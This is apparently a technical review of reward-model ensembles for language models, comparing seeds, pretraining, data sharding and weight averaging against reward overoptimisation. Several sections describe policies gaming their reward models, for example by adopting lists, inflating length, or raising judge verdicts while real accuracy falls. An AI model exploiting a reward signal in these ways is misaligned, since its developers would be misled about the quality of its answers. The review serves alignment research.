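Varying the finetuning seed improved on the single model by 4.3 percentage points, though some of that gain may come from selecting the best members. Pretraining the members separately added another 1.6 points, but this slightly overstates the effect of the pretraining seed because Mustafa and colleagues also finetuned each of those models with four learning-rate schedules. The separately pretrained ensemble outperformed the ensemble with varied hyperparameters by 0.9 points.

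The gains in language were smaller. Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model*, finetuned one BERT model with 20 seeds and formed ensembles of five. (The kernel study described earlier is by a different Kobayashi.) On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, ensembling raised the score from 83.5 to 84.3. On STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are, it raised the score from 88.4 to 89.0. They suspected that the models lacked diversity, and noted that an earlier study of the T5 language model had found the same weakness on almost every task.

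Their remedy was to give each member a different part of the network. They removed 30% of the weights, using a random penalty to steer each seed towards removing different ones, and then finetuned the rest. On MRPC, this raised the gain from combining five members from 0.9 to 1.5 points and barely changed the accuracy of single members. Without the random penalty, members kept nearly the same weights (99% overlap) but the gain was still 1.1 points, which suggests that small differences in structure can produce useful differences in predictions.

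The method stopped helping when removing weights harmed the members. On SST-2, the sentiment task, Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues had to reduce the share of removed weights to 20%, and even then the members' average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 91.1%. The gain from combining members rose from 0.55 to 0.81 points, which almost exactly offset that loss and left the more diverse ensemble at 91.90%, compared with 91.93% for the ordinary one.

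## Experiments on reward models that differ only in their seeds

In experiments on finetune ensembles, whose members share a pretrained model but have different finetuning seeds, two members often give their highest scores to different responses, and averaging their scores helps. But the members also score some of the same features too highly, and policies trained against them drift towards those features.

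### Disagreement as a guide to error

Human comparisons are expensive, and Gleave and Irving wanted to reduce the number needed. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* they tested active learning, in which an algorithm picks the pairs that people label. If ensemble members disagree most on the pairs they are most likely to get wrong, labelling those pairs should improve them the most. Every member started from the same 417-million-parameter language model and got a new random scoring layer and its own random sample of the data.

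The algorithm drew 16 unlabelled pairs of summaries at random, chose one, and saw which summary a person had preferred. It repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving compared random choice with three other rules:

- Take the pair whose predicted preference is closest to 50%.
- Take the pair on which the members' predicted probabilities vary most.
- Pick a member at random and take the pair to which it gives the highest reward (Thompson sampling).

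Over five training seeds, none of the three did significantly better than random choice.

That could have happened because all the pairs were about equally informative, in which case no rule would help. To test whether disagreement tracks error, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human comparisons and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They drew new labels from these probabilities and trained ensembles on part of the data. They measured the error on each pair as the KL divergence between the ensemble's predicted preference and the true one. The rank correlation between this error and the variance among members was 0.25 for an ensemble of 3 and 0.36 for an ensemble of 42. Ensembles whose members differed only in their seeds, and not also in resampled training data, tended to do slightly worse, but the confidence intervals overlapped.

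Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model, and suggested pretraining several. They had no ensemble of separately pretrained models with which to test this conjecture.

A correlation of 0.36 is better than it sounds, because a good uncertainty estimate predicts only how large an error is likely to be, and the actual error on a pair still depends on chance. If errors were normally distributed and their variance typically differed by a factor of 2.7 between pairs, even the exact variances would have a rank correlation of only about 0.4 with the squared errors. The failure of active learning is therefore stronger evidence against these ensembles than the correlation is.

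Gleave and Irving seem optimistic in extrapolating that an ensemble of thousands might estimate uncertainty well enough. For roughly normal predictions, a variance estimated from 42 members already has a standard error of about 22% of the true variance, compared with 100% for 3 members, so adding more members would remove little sampling noise.

### Five pretraining seeds by five finetuning seeds

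Eisenstein and colleagues made the missing comparison in 2023. For each task and model size, they built 25 reward models on T5, a Google language model, with 220 million (base), 770 million (large) or 3 billion (XL) parameters. The first two tasks were summarising Reddit posts (TL;DR) and answering as a helpful chatbot (Helpfulness). In the third (XSum/NLI), the reward model checked whether a news summary was consistent with its article.

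The choice of seed hardly affected accuracy on held-out examples from the same data. The XL models averaged 71.4% accuracy on TL;DR with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points, and the standard deviation never exceeded 1.2 points for any task or size. The 25 models would look interchangeable to a developer who checked only validation accuracy.

The reward models were not interchangeable once best-of-n selection had chosen the responses. Each XL model picked the best of 64 summaries, and the other models scored its choice. An unselected summary scored 0.67 on average. The selected summaries averaged 2.88 from the model that picked them, 2.63 from models with the same pretraining seed, and 2.35 from models with a different pretraining seed. The improvement over an unselected summary was therefore 89% as large when measured by models with the same pretraining seed, and 76% as large when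 measured by models with a different one. Both percentages probably overstate the real improvement, since all these models learned from the same human preferences.

The next table shows how often two reward models picked the same top response. Two models choosing at random would agree on 1.6% of TL;DR prompts and 3.1% of Helpfulness prompts.

| Model size | TL;DR, best of 64, same pretraining seed | TL;DR, different pretraining seed | Helpfulness, best of 32, same pretraining seed | Helpfulness, different pretraining seed |
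|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59% | 30% | 55% | 32% |
| Large | 55% | 26% | 51% | 32% |
| XL | 43% | 26% | 47% | 35% |

Pretraining seeds matter more than finetuning seeds, but finetuning seeds still matter a good deal. Two XL models that differed only in their finetuning seed gave their highest scores to different summaries on 57% of TL;DR prompts. Agreement across finetuning seeds fell as model size increased, while agreement across pretraining seeds changed little. Some of these disagreements may be trivial, because the best few of 64 summaries can be almost equally good.

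With only two summaries to choose from, XL models disagreed on 14% of pairs if they shared a pretraining seed and on 22% if they did not. The correlation $\rho$ between two models' mistakes can be estimated from $d = 2a(1-a)(1-\rho)$, where $d$ is their disagreement rate and $a$ is their accuracy. At 71.4% accuracy, $\rho$ is about 0.65 for a shared pretraining seed and 0.46 for different ones. These estimates are rough because the accuracy comes from human-labelled pairs and the disagreement from the policy's own summaries. Wrong human labels also push both correlations up, since each one counts as a mistake that both models make.

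The reward models disagreed more as reinforcement learning progressed. As the policy trained on TL;DR, Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five summaries per post every 2,000 steps and compared how the reward models ranked them. The average rank correlation fell, especially with a weak KL penalty, and was lower between models with different pretraining seeds. An earlier version of the work, *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, describes the resulting policies as heavily influenced by the reward model's pretraining seed.

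### What the two kinds of ensemble gain

To test whether the extra diversity helped, Eisenstein and colleagues used the average score of five reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries or 32 chatbot answers. They then used a larger T5 reward model to measure how often the chosen response beat one from the starting policy.

| Task and model size | Average single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
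|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, base | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| TL;DR, large | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| TL;DR, XL | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Helpfulness, base | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Helpfulness, large | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Helpfulness, XL | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The pretrain ensemble did best in every row. The finetune ensemble achieved between 38% and 70% of the pretrain ensemble's gain over a single model, without any extra pretraining. Results were similar when PaLM 2, a separate language model, was also used to judge the XL models. It rated single models significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. It rated pretrain ensembles significantly better than finetune ensembles on TL;DR, with no significant difference between them on Helpfulness.

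A single larger reward model can do about as well as an ensemble. On TL;DR, one XL model with 3 billion parameters scored 85.3%, while a pretrain ensemble of five large models with 3.85 billion parameters in total scored 85.0%. On Helpfulness, the ensemble was slightly ahead, at 79.2% against 77.9%.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the ensembles. With base-size reward models on Helpfulness, halving the KL penalty from 0.05 to 0.025 lowered the score the larger model gave the policy from 1.03 to −0.35 for single models, from 1.50 to 0.04 for finetune ensembles and from 1.75 to 1.22 for pretrain ensembles. The policy overoptimised all three, but the pretrain ensemble much less. At XL size, the difference between the two kinds of ensemble could disappear. With the weakest penalty on TL;DR, averaging gave 2.36 for the finetune ensemble and 2.37 for the pretrain ensemble, against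 1.73 for a single model. Using the median instead gave 2.21 for the finetune ensemble and 2.43 for the pretrain ensemble.

Part of the pretrain ensembles' advantage could come from the different text each model saw, but different text is probably not essential. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), ensembles of language models with 300 million parameters kept most of their benefit when only the initial weights or only the order of the data varied, with the order helping slightly more. (These ensembles predicted text and did not score responses.)

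### Reward hacks that pretraining seeds leave in place

Eisenstein and colleagues also looked at what the policies wrote. They trained policies against a pretrain ensemble of five T5-large reward models, using the mean score, and against each member alone. The outputs changed in similar ways:

- **Helpfulness:** about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data had a list format. The share rose to about 50% for the ensemble's policy and for the policies of three members.
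- **TL;DR:** summaries grew for the ensemble and its members. The ensemble's policy doubled their length, and its longest overlap with the original post also doubled.
- **XSum/NLI:** summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, for the ensemble and for all five members.

The longer summaries stem from the comparison data, in which people slightly preferred summaries that were longer or copied more. The policy exaggerated both traits far beyond anything in the comparisons. Every ensemble member learns from the same comparisons, so no choice of pretraining seed removes this bias.

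The lists are harder to explain, since they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. They are also weaker evidence of a mistake shared by the whole ensemble, because only three of the five members produced the full effect. Averaging the members' scores still didn't prevent the lists. Taking the minimum might have, but only if the other two members gave lists low scores. Their own policies don't establish this, because those policies could have avoided lists simply because something else scored well.

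Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement within an ensemble is a good warning near the decision boundary, where the two responses have similar scores, but not far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. In the linear example, the two reward models have weights of 1 and 0.9 on length, so they favour a response that is 10 units longer by margins of 10 and 9. The mean margin minus one standard deviation is still 9. The standard deviation grows with the difference in length, but the mean margin grows 19 times as fast.

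Factuality was the one task where using different pretraining seeds made little difference. Both kinds of ensemble improved only slightly on single models. Eisenstein and colleagues think every reward model for this task allowed the same simple strategy of writing short summaries, which make fewer claims that could be wrong.

### A more favourable result with synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion in the same year, using only finetune ensembles. Each ensemble had five members, which shared the same pretrained model, data and hyperparameters but differed in the initial scoring layer and the order of the data. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the labels. The members had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion.

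They compared the mean, the minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the labels at random, to imitate disagreement between human labellers. With members of 44 million parameters and best-of-n selection up to $n = 12{,}500$, the results were as follows:

- With clean labels, all three rules raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single model.
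- With flipped labels, the gain was up to about 75% (the abstract gives 70%). The mean suffered overoptimisation, while the minimum and the variance penalty did not.

In reinforcement learning, taking the ensemble's minimum reward or penalising its variance reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it on its own. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as strong, which limited the policy's improvement. Ensembles of four or five members gave most of the benefit.

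Finetuning with different seeds produced models with different weaknesses. Among the five single models, the one with the highest validation loss showed no overoptimisation under best-of-n, while others with lower losses did.

The variance among members also acted as a warning. During reinforcement learning on the mean score, it roughly tripled with clean labels and rose 2.5-fold with flipped ones. When the policy paid a penalty for variance, the rise with flipped labels was only about 20%. The variance also started much higher with flipped labels than with clean ones. Under the lazy theory, members with the same kernel and squared loss would disagree equally whatever the labels were, so this is a sign that these reward models did not train lazily. (The variance of a single response's score depends on each model's offset and scale as well, so the comparison isn't clean.)

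#### The size of the improvement

A 75% gain in gold score is less dramatic than it sounds, because reward scores have no natural zero. An increase from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75% gain, but if 1 is added to every score, which changes no preference, the same increase is a 21% gain.

Win rates don't have this problem. In the run with flipped labels and 44-million-parameter members, the ensembles' choices beat those of a single reward model on 57.8% of prompts for the mean, 58.3% for the minimum and 58.2% for the variance penalty. With 1.3-billion-parameter members, the mean won 72.3% and the variance penalty 73.8%. These are solid gains, but the three rules' results are very close, which fits Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that the choice of rule makes little difference.

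#### Why synthetic labels may flatter an ensemble

Coste and colleagues used the same gold model to label the data and to score the results, a design that leaves out the shared errors caused by labellers' biases. If the gold model gives high scores to long answers, then long answers are good by definition, and a reward model that learns this has made no error. Human labellers can share a preference unrelated to quality, which every ensemble member then learns from the data and the policy exploits.

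Random label flips don't reproduce the systematic biases of human labellers. Flipping a quarter of the labels turns a true preference of 90% into 70% and leaves an even preference at 50%, so the correct ranking stays the same but is harder to learn. A human bias towards length would change the ranking, in the same direction for every ensemble member.

Stopping overoptimisation against the gold model doesn't stop a policy from making things up, and the gold score can miss these errors. One sample prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning with the two conservative rules produced four answers that named Seattle-Tacoma airport but placed it about 10.7, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away. Coste and colleagues describe the conservative methods' answers as strong, and the answers were less repetitive than some from single reward models, but at least three of the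 distances must be wrong.

The experiments also used training pairs from different sources. Coste and colleagues trained their reward models on pairs written by the starting policy, so the training data included responses in its style. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, the Helpfulness pairs came from a different model with 52 billion parameters, so the reward models had to score responses that were less like their training data.

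The amount of optimisation seems a less likely explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their policies roughly to convergence, while most of Coste and colleagues' runs stopped after 3,000 steps. But Coste and colleagues also had a run of 10,000 steps with a small KL penalty that stayed stable, and their best-of-n selection went far beyond 64 responses. The two studies differ in so many ways that we can't tell from comparing them which difference matters most. Both find that a finetune ensemble usually beats the average single reward model, but they disagree about whether it eliminates overoptimisation. On that question, the experiments with human labels deserve more weight.

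### Ten scoring layers on one model

Banerjee and colleagues described their ten reward models from 2025 as independently trained, but the appendix shows that the models shared almost everything. Their wide range of scores therefore does not necessarily contradict the idea that different seeds give similar models. Banerjee and colleagues first trained one complete reward model, built on Gemma-2B-IT, on about 50,000 preference pairs, and stopped when the loss reached 0.3. They then froze the language model, attached nine more scoring layers beside the original one, and trained only the ten scoring layers for another half pass through the data.

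All ten layers produced their scores in the same forward pass, so they saw the same pairs in the same order. The scoring layers differed only in their starting weights and in the original layer's head start. This is a much narrower source of variety than in Coste and colleagues' ensembles, whose members also differed in data order.

The scores still varied a lot. On four benchmark datasets covering chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, the variance of the ten scores for a preferred answer averaged more than 4. The margins between preferred and rejected answers also varied substantially, so the layers differed by more than a constant added to every score.

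Much of this variation may be left over from the random initial weights. The AdamW optimiser moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 that decays over 2,060 steps, a weight can move by only about 0.01 in total. If the initial weights in the new layers had a standard deviation of 0.02, as they often do in language models, a large part of each random initialisation remained after training, and that part is independent of the labels.

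Variance in the margins also doesn't mean that the layers ranked answers differently. Margins of 3, 6 and 9 have a sample variance of 9, yet all three favour the same answer. Evidence of useful diversity would have to include how often the layers picked different winners and whether they were wrong on different pairs. Banerjee and colleagues report neither, and layers that read the same frozen features could easily make the same mistakes.

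One experiment tested whether using the ensemble's variance in training helps a policy. It compared 80 GPT-2 policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty to 80 trained with that penalty multiplied by the ensemble's variance, using a larger reward model to score them. In the first group, 29% did worse than the starting policy, compared with 5% in the second, and average reward did not differ significantly. The ensemble's disagreement may have been informative, but the stronger penalty could also explain the improvement, since the variances averaged above 4 and so made the second penalty several times stronger. Testing a constant penalty of the same average strength would show how much of the benefit came from knowing which responses were uncertain.

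Ensembles that share everything except the scoring layer may also be weaker in practice. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a different reward-model design, cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear scoring layers.

### Inherited biases in newer models

Finetuning seeds also change the behaviour of more recent language models. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five training procedures on three language models with three seeds each, varying the data order, the initial LoRA weights and the sampling during reinforcement learning. Models trained on the same examples could give different answers and receive different rewards. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, generally made the results less sensitive to the seed. Because the study tested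 policies rather than reward models, it is only indirect evidence about reward-model ensembles.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) measured cognitive biases in language models finetuned on the same instructions with three seeds. The bias scores varied moderately across seeds, but their average correlated strongly with the scores of the original finetuned model. Averaging over seeds is therefore a good way to measure a model's biases, but it does not remove the bias that the members of a reward-model ensemble share.

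Some of the bias that reward models share comes from the pretrained model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical preference data and hyperparameters. They then used each model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about personal achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma-based ones ranked words about love and relationships higher. In a run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted.

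Christian and colleagues fixed the seeds, so we can't use their training runs to compare the effect of the pretrained model with that of the seed. But the same split appeared across ten public reward models, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one seed. All members of a finetune ensemble start with the same leaning, whatever their seeds. More data can weaken that leaning. Training on around 100,000 pairs or more closed most of the gap between Llama and Gemma on these words, but not the gap between either of them and Qwen.

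*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models also inherit a tendency to score text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, even after accounting for the preference data. If a policy and all members of an ensemble come from the same base model, the members may all overrate the policy's responses.

Using different model families does not guarantee safety either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a Qwen model to solve school mathematics problems and rewarded it with the average verdict of four language models: the Qwen model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. These judges gave their verdicts in response to a prompt and had no preference training. Accuracy rose at first but fell with longer training, while the average verdict kept improving.

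## Changing the data, the hyperparameters or the pretrained model

Reward models that differ only in their finetuning seeds share many mistakes, but few developers can afford to pretrain a separate language model for each ensemble member. A cheaper option is to give each member different preference pairs, different training settings or a different public pretrained model, none of which requires a new term in the loss. The table compares the costs for an ensemble of $J$ members.

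| What differs between members | Training | Scoring a response | What members still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shards of the preference data | About one full run in total | $J$ models | Labellers, source of the pairs, pretrained model |
| Bootstrap samples of the data | $J$ runs | $J$ models | The same, plus many of the pairs |
| Training settings | $J$ runs | $J$ models, or one with averaged weights | All the pairs, pretrained model |
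| Pretrained model | $J$ runs, often with separate tuning | $J$ models with no common layers | All the pairs, labellers |

Ensemble members built on the same pretrained model can also share its frozen weights and each keep only their own LoRA adapter, which further reduces the computing resources needed for the first three options.

### Bootstrap samples and shards

A bootstrap sample of a dataset with $M$ pairs consists of $M$ random draws with replacement. Each pair is missing from the sample with probability $(1-1/M)^M$, about 37% for large $M$. Each ensemble member therefore trains on about 63% of the distinct pairs, and any two members share about 40% of the dataset.

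Shards don't overlap, but each contains only $M/J$ pairs. Training on less data may be tolerable, because Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable gold score grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$. By that rule, a member trained on 20,000 comparisons instead of 100,000 loses only about 7% of its achievable score.

Both methods expose errors that depend on which pairs are in the sample, but they are much less useful against a bias in the labels. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and the dataset contains 10,000 such pairs. Across bootstrap samples, that share has a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so the longer answer wins between 59% and 61% of the time in nearly every member's training data. With five shards of 2,000 pairs, the standard deviation is still only 1.1 points. Every member therefore learns the bias, and their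 disagreement barely reveals it.

Gleave and Irving (2022) ran the only direct test of resampling on language reward models. Resampled data had a small advantage, but it was within the error bars, so resampling may have helped slightly or not at all.

### Better results with ensembles of policies

Two newer studies found clearer benefits from varying the data, but in ensembles of policies rather than reward models. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. Several policies answer each question, and answers that agree with the ensemble's majority earn higher rewards. On synthetic arithmetic problems, accuracy rose from 57.4% to 67.6% when the ensemble's majority vote replaced a single policy's.

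Tan and colleagues compared two ways to divide the training data. With data sharding, each policy learns from its own share of the questions, using all the policies' answers to them. With model sharding, each policy learns from every question but gets only some of the answers. Data sharding produced a larger gap between the majority vote's accuracy and the policies' average accuracy. This gap is the spread when the loss counts wrong answers.

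All the policies started from the same weights, so the researchers could watch diversity develop in their main experiment.

| Training completed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence between the policies' answers | 0.014 | 0.071 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.068 |
| Gain of the vote over the average policy (percentage points) | 0.5 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

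Between the 40% mark and the end of training, the divergence fell by only 14%, while the gain from voting fell by 58%. The policies still gave different answers, but those differences had become much less useful, and monitoring the divergence alone would have missed this.

Using more policies did not improve the final model either. With a fixed budget of 16 answers per question, going from two policies to eight increased the gain from voting, from 3.8 to 5.1 points, and quadrupled memory use, but average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 37.5% to 37.2%. Tan and colleagues attribute this to noise, since each of the eight policies generated only two answers per question.

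Menet, Krause and Rahimi (2026), in *POETS*, tested bootstrapping itself. A policy trained with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ is optimal for some reward function, which one can recover from its probabilities:

$$r_\pi(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + C(x)$$

An ensemble of policies is also an ensemble of implicit reward functions. POETS trains a shared language model along with a separate LoRA adapter on the final layer for each policy. It gives every new response a separate random weight for each policy, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. In a large dataset, the number of times a bootstrap sample contains a given example follows nearly the same distribution, so the weights imitate bootstrapping even when data arrive in batches.

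Menet and colleagues tested how much the bootstrap contributed by replacing each weight $w$ with $\lambda w + 1 - \lambda$ and lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0. At $\lambda = 0$, all the policies learn from the same data and differ only through the random matrix $A$ in their adapters. Bootstrapping made the policies clearly more diverse than the random matrices alone did.

The ensemble's disagreement also tracked its errors. On three molecular design tasks, the correlation between the variance of the implicit rewards and the squared error was between 0.47 and 0.50. Even perfect variances could not reach 1. If the error is normal with variance $v$, and $v$ itself differs between responses, the correlation is

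$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{3\,\mathrm{Var}(v) + 2\,(\mathbb{E}v)^2}} < \frac{1}{\sqrt 3} \approx 0.577$$

Menet and colleagues conclude that the ensemble is close to optimally calibrated. That goes too far, because dividing all the predicted variances by 100 would leave the correlation the same. The correlation shows that the variances identify which predictions are less certain, but it doesn't show that they are the right size.

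### Why reward models may behave differently

Policies and reward models differ in several ways that could make bootstrapping less useful for reward models.

POETS gets its rewards from programs, such as unit tests or predictors of molecular properties, so the rewards are correct by definition. The policies' remaining errors come largely from too little data, which a bootstrap detects. Human preference labels add biases that every bootstrap sample contains.

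The policies also collect new data as they train. If a policy overrates a response, it tends to produce that response, receives a low reward and becomes less likely to produce it again. A reward-model ensemble usually trains on a fixed dataset, so its errors aren't corrected when a policy starts to exploit them.

Differences between policies also add up over a long response. If two policies differ by a KL divergence of only 0.01 at each token, the total over 500 tokens is 5, so they will often write quite different texts even if they would rank a given set of responses almost identically. In the best POETS runs, the divergence between policies came close to its maximum within the first 5% of training, but this is much weaker evidence of diversity than a similar result for reward models would be.

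In voting on mathematics problems, the wrong votes can be split among many different numbers, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Voting on preference pairs lacks this advantage because each pair has only one wrong choice, and all the mistaken members vote for it.

The POETS design is also technically difficult to copy for reward models. Its adapters change a layer with one output for every token in the vocabulary, and raising their rank from 16 to 256 made the policies more diverse. (The kernel argument for LoRA predicts the opposite, although here the adapters sit on one layer and the shared model trains too.) When a reward model's final layer has a single output, as it often does, the correction $BA$ is a single row of numbers whatever the rank. The design then reduces to several scoring layers on one model, as in the ensemble of Banerjee and colleagues.

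The low overhead of POETS is also partly specific to policies. Using sixteen members added 7.7% to the running time and 16.8% to peak memory, but most of the running time was spent generating text, which takes the same time for any number of members. The training step alone took 26% longer. Reward-model training involves no text generation, so 26% is the more relevant figure.

### Dealing batches to reward models in turn

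The most encouraging test with actual reward models is in *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a paper by a ByteDance team about a system that chooses and arranges the products, videos and advertisements in a shopping feed. Three reward models predict the clicks, orders and sales that a complete list will produce. They start from different random weights, and the system assigns training batches to them in turn, so each learns from a different third of the data. The policy then trains on the mean of their scores minus 0.01 times the standard deviation.

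In a randomised test on live traffic, the policy trained with a single reward model raised sales per user by 1.41% over the previous system, while the policy trained with the ensemble raised them by 2.63%. The order was reversed offline, where the gain in sales value estimated from reward-model scores was 33.7% for the single-model policy and 28.7% for the ensemble policy. Overoptimisation would produce a higher score with a worse real outcome, although the offline and live figures measure different quantities.

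The test compares complete scoring systems, so the improvement could come from averaging, the separate data, the different initial weights or the penalty. The penalty is the least likely explanation because, with a coefficient of 0.01, it can reverse the order of two lists only when the gap between their mean scores is less than 1% of the gap between their standard deviations. The test did not include three reward models trained on all the data, which would have shown whether separate batches mattered. The reported significance tests compare each policy only with the old system, not with the other policies.

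Shopping is a favourable case for splitting the data between models. The system produces so much data that each model loses little by training on only a third of it. Clicks and purchases are also a much better measure of what the company wants than a labeller's choice between two responses is of their quality.

### Training settings and averaged weights

When ensemble members differ in learning rate, dropout or starting checkpoint, each can still train on all the preference data. In the image experiments by Mustafa and colleagues, ensembles with varied hyperparameters were 0.7 percentage points more accurate than those that varied only the finetuning seed. However, each member needs a separate training run, and some settings produce worse models.

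Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, used this kind of variety but avoided the cost of running several reward models. Their method finetunes $J$ reward models with weights $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_J$ and uses the single model whose weights are the average, $\bar\phi$. An expansion around the average shows when this resembles an ordinary ensemble:

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j r(\phi_j) \approx r(\bar\phi) + \frac{1}{2J}\sum_j (\phi_j-\bar\phi)^\top H\,(\phi_j-\bar\phi)$$

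Here $H$ contains the second derivatives of the score with respect to the weights. The first-order terms cancel because the deviations sum to zero. In lazy training the score is linear in the weights, so the last term is zero and averaging the weights gives exactly the same score as averaging the outputs. Otherwise the difference between the two scores grows with the square of the distance between members.

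Members must differ for averaging to cancel their differences, but if they are too far apart, their average can work badly. A shared pretrained model keeps them close enough, which is why the method fails for networks trained from scratch. To keep them closer still, Ramé and colleagues start from a scoring layer already trained on frozen features. This removes the random scoring layer, one of the main sources of variety in an ordinary finetune ensemble.

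They replaced that variety with different data orders, learning rates and dropout rates. They also started some members from different checkpoints of the supervised finetuning that comes before preference training. To test whether the weights could still be averaged, they interpolated between pairs of reward models and measured accuracy on 92,000 comparisons of summaries written by other language models. The interpolated models were at least as accurate as the weighted average of the pair's accuracies, and the gains were larger for more diverse pairs. But the effect was small, since all the accuracies lay between about 75.8% and 76.5%.

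The effect on reinforcement learning was much larger. The policy trained against an average of six reward models beat the one trained against the best single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Averaging ten models delayed overoptimisation further but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the last four models were individually less accurate. Averaged models also worked best with a weaker KL penalty than a single model did.

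These results are weaker evidence against ordinary ensembles than they look. Ramé and colleagues tested an output-averaging ensemble with only two members because of the computing it required, so the 79.4% doesn't come from comparing six averaged models with an ensemble of six. PaLM-L, the language model that judged those comparisons, had also labelled the training data, so any bias it had counted as the truth, as with a gold reward model.

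#### What weight averaging does to shared errors

Ramé and colleagues explain the method's advantage with a simplified model in which each training run learns feature $j$ with probability $p_j$. In a large ensemble, averaging the outputs gives that feature a weight of $p_j$. Averaging the weights gives it $p_j^2$, because the feature must appear in both the hidden layers and the scoring layer. A quirk that one run in five learns therefore has a weight of 0.2 in an ensemble but only 0.04 in the averaged model.

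This is consistent with their experiment in which 25% of the training labels were flipped. Averaging weights fitted the flipped labels less closely than averaging outputs did, and was more accurate on summaries from other models. Each run memorises wrong labels in its own way, so averaging the weights tends to remove that memorisation.

The same formula suggests a risk for reward overoptimisation. Suppose every run learns to favour long answers, but only half of them learn to detect a subtle factual error. An ensemble gives length twice the weight of the factual check, while the averaged model gives it four times the weight. Weight averaging favours whatever the members have in common, including their mistakes. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies on length, the averaged model will probably do so too. The averaged model also gives only one score, which can't show whether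 the members disagree.

#### A later alternative

*UMM-RM*, a 2026 method, builds the variety into one reward model. It copies each selected feed-forward layer of a language model into eight experts. One expert processes every token, while a small router chooses which of the other seven to use. After preference training, it merges the eight back into one layer, with 75% of the weight on the expert that is always active.

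In reinforcement learning with TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, versions that activated four or six of the seven optional experts generally reached higher gold scores than both weight averaging and ensembles of four seeds. The weight-averaging baseline was weaker than the version in *WARM* because it combined only three reward models, trained with different learning rates.

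The accuracy results also raise doubts about the baselines. On pairs that test helpfulness, the ordinary reward model chose the preferred response 44.6% of the time, which is below chance. The mean of four seeds reached 55.0% and the best merged model 57.6%. A method that beats such weak reward models may not improve on well-trained ones.

### Adding a different pretrained model

Reward models can inherit different biases from different pretrained models, as Christian and colleagues found for Llama and Gemma. Combining them could therefore cancel errors that remain when every member of the ensemble shares one pretrained model. But a new pretrained model may also be better on its own, and an accuracy score doesn't separate that benefit from the benefit of diversity.

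Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, averaged the scores of two reward models that can judge responses about images as well as text. They built one on Qwen2.5-VL and the other on InternVL3, and trained both on the same seven datasets. The table shows accuracy (%) on one multimodal benchmark, the average of three multimodal benchmarks including that one, and the average of two text benchmarks.

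| Reward model | VL-Reward Bench | Multimodal average | Text average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 79.9 | 81.0 | 74.8 |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 79.9 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| Mean of the two | 83.4 | 82.6 | 80.7 |
| Mean with a text-only Qwen3 model added | 83.4 | 82.6 | 82.7 |

VL-Reward Bench gives the clearest evidence that the two models make different mistakes. Both are 79.9% accurate on it, so the increase to 83.4% can't come from one being stronger.

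On average, the ensemble scores above the mean of its two members by similar amounts on multimodal tasks (3.1 points) and text (2.8 points). It beats its better member by 1.6 points on multimodal tasks but falls 0.4 points short of it on text, because the two models are 2.9 points apart on multimodal tasks and 6.3 points apart on text. A pair beats its better member only when its gain over the members' mean exceeds half the gap between them.

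Adding the text-only Qwen3 model to the ensemble raised the text average by two points. Zhang and colleagues credit this to diversity, but it could equally well be because the new model is better at judging text. They found that text-only models judged text better than Qwen2.5-VL when both were trained on the same text data. To show a benefit from diversity, the three-model ensemble would have to beat the new model alone, but the comparison of ensembles doesn't include that result. The multimodal scores didn't change, presumably because a text-only model can't judge images.

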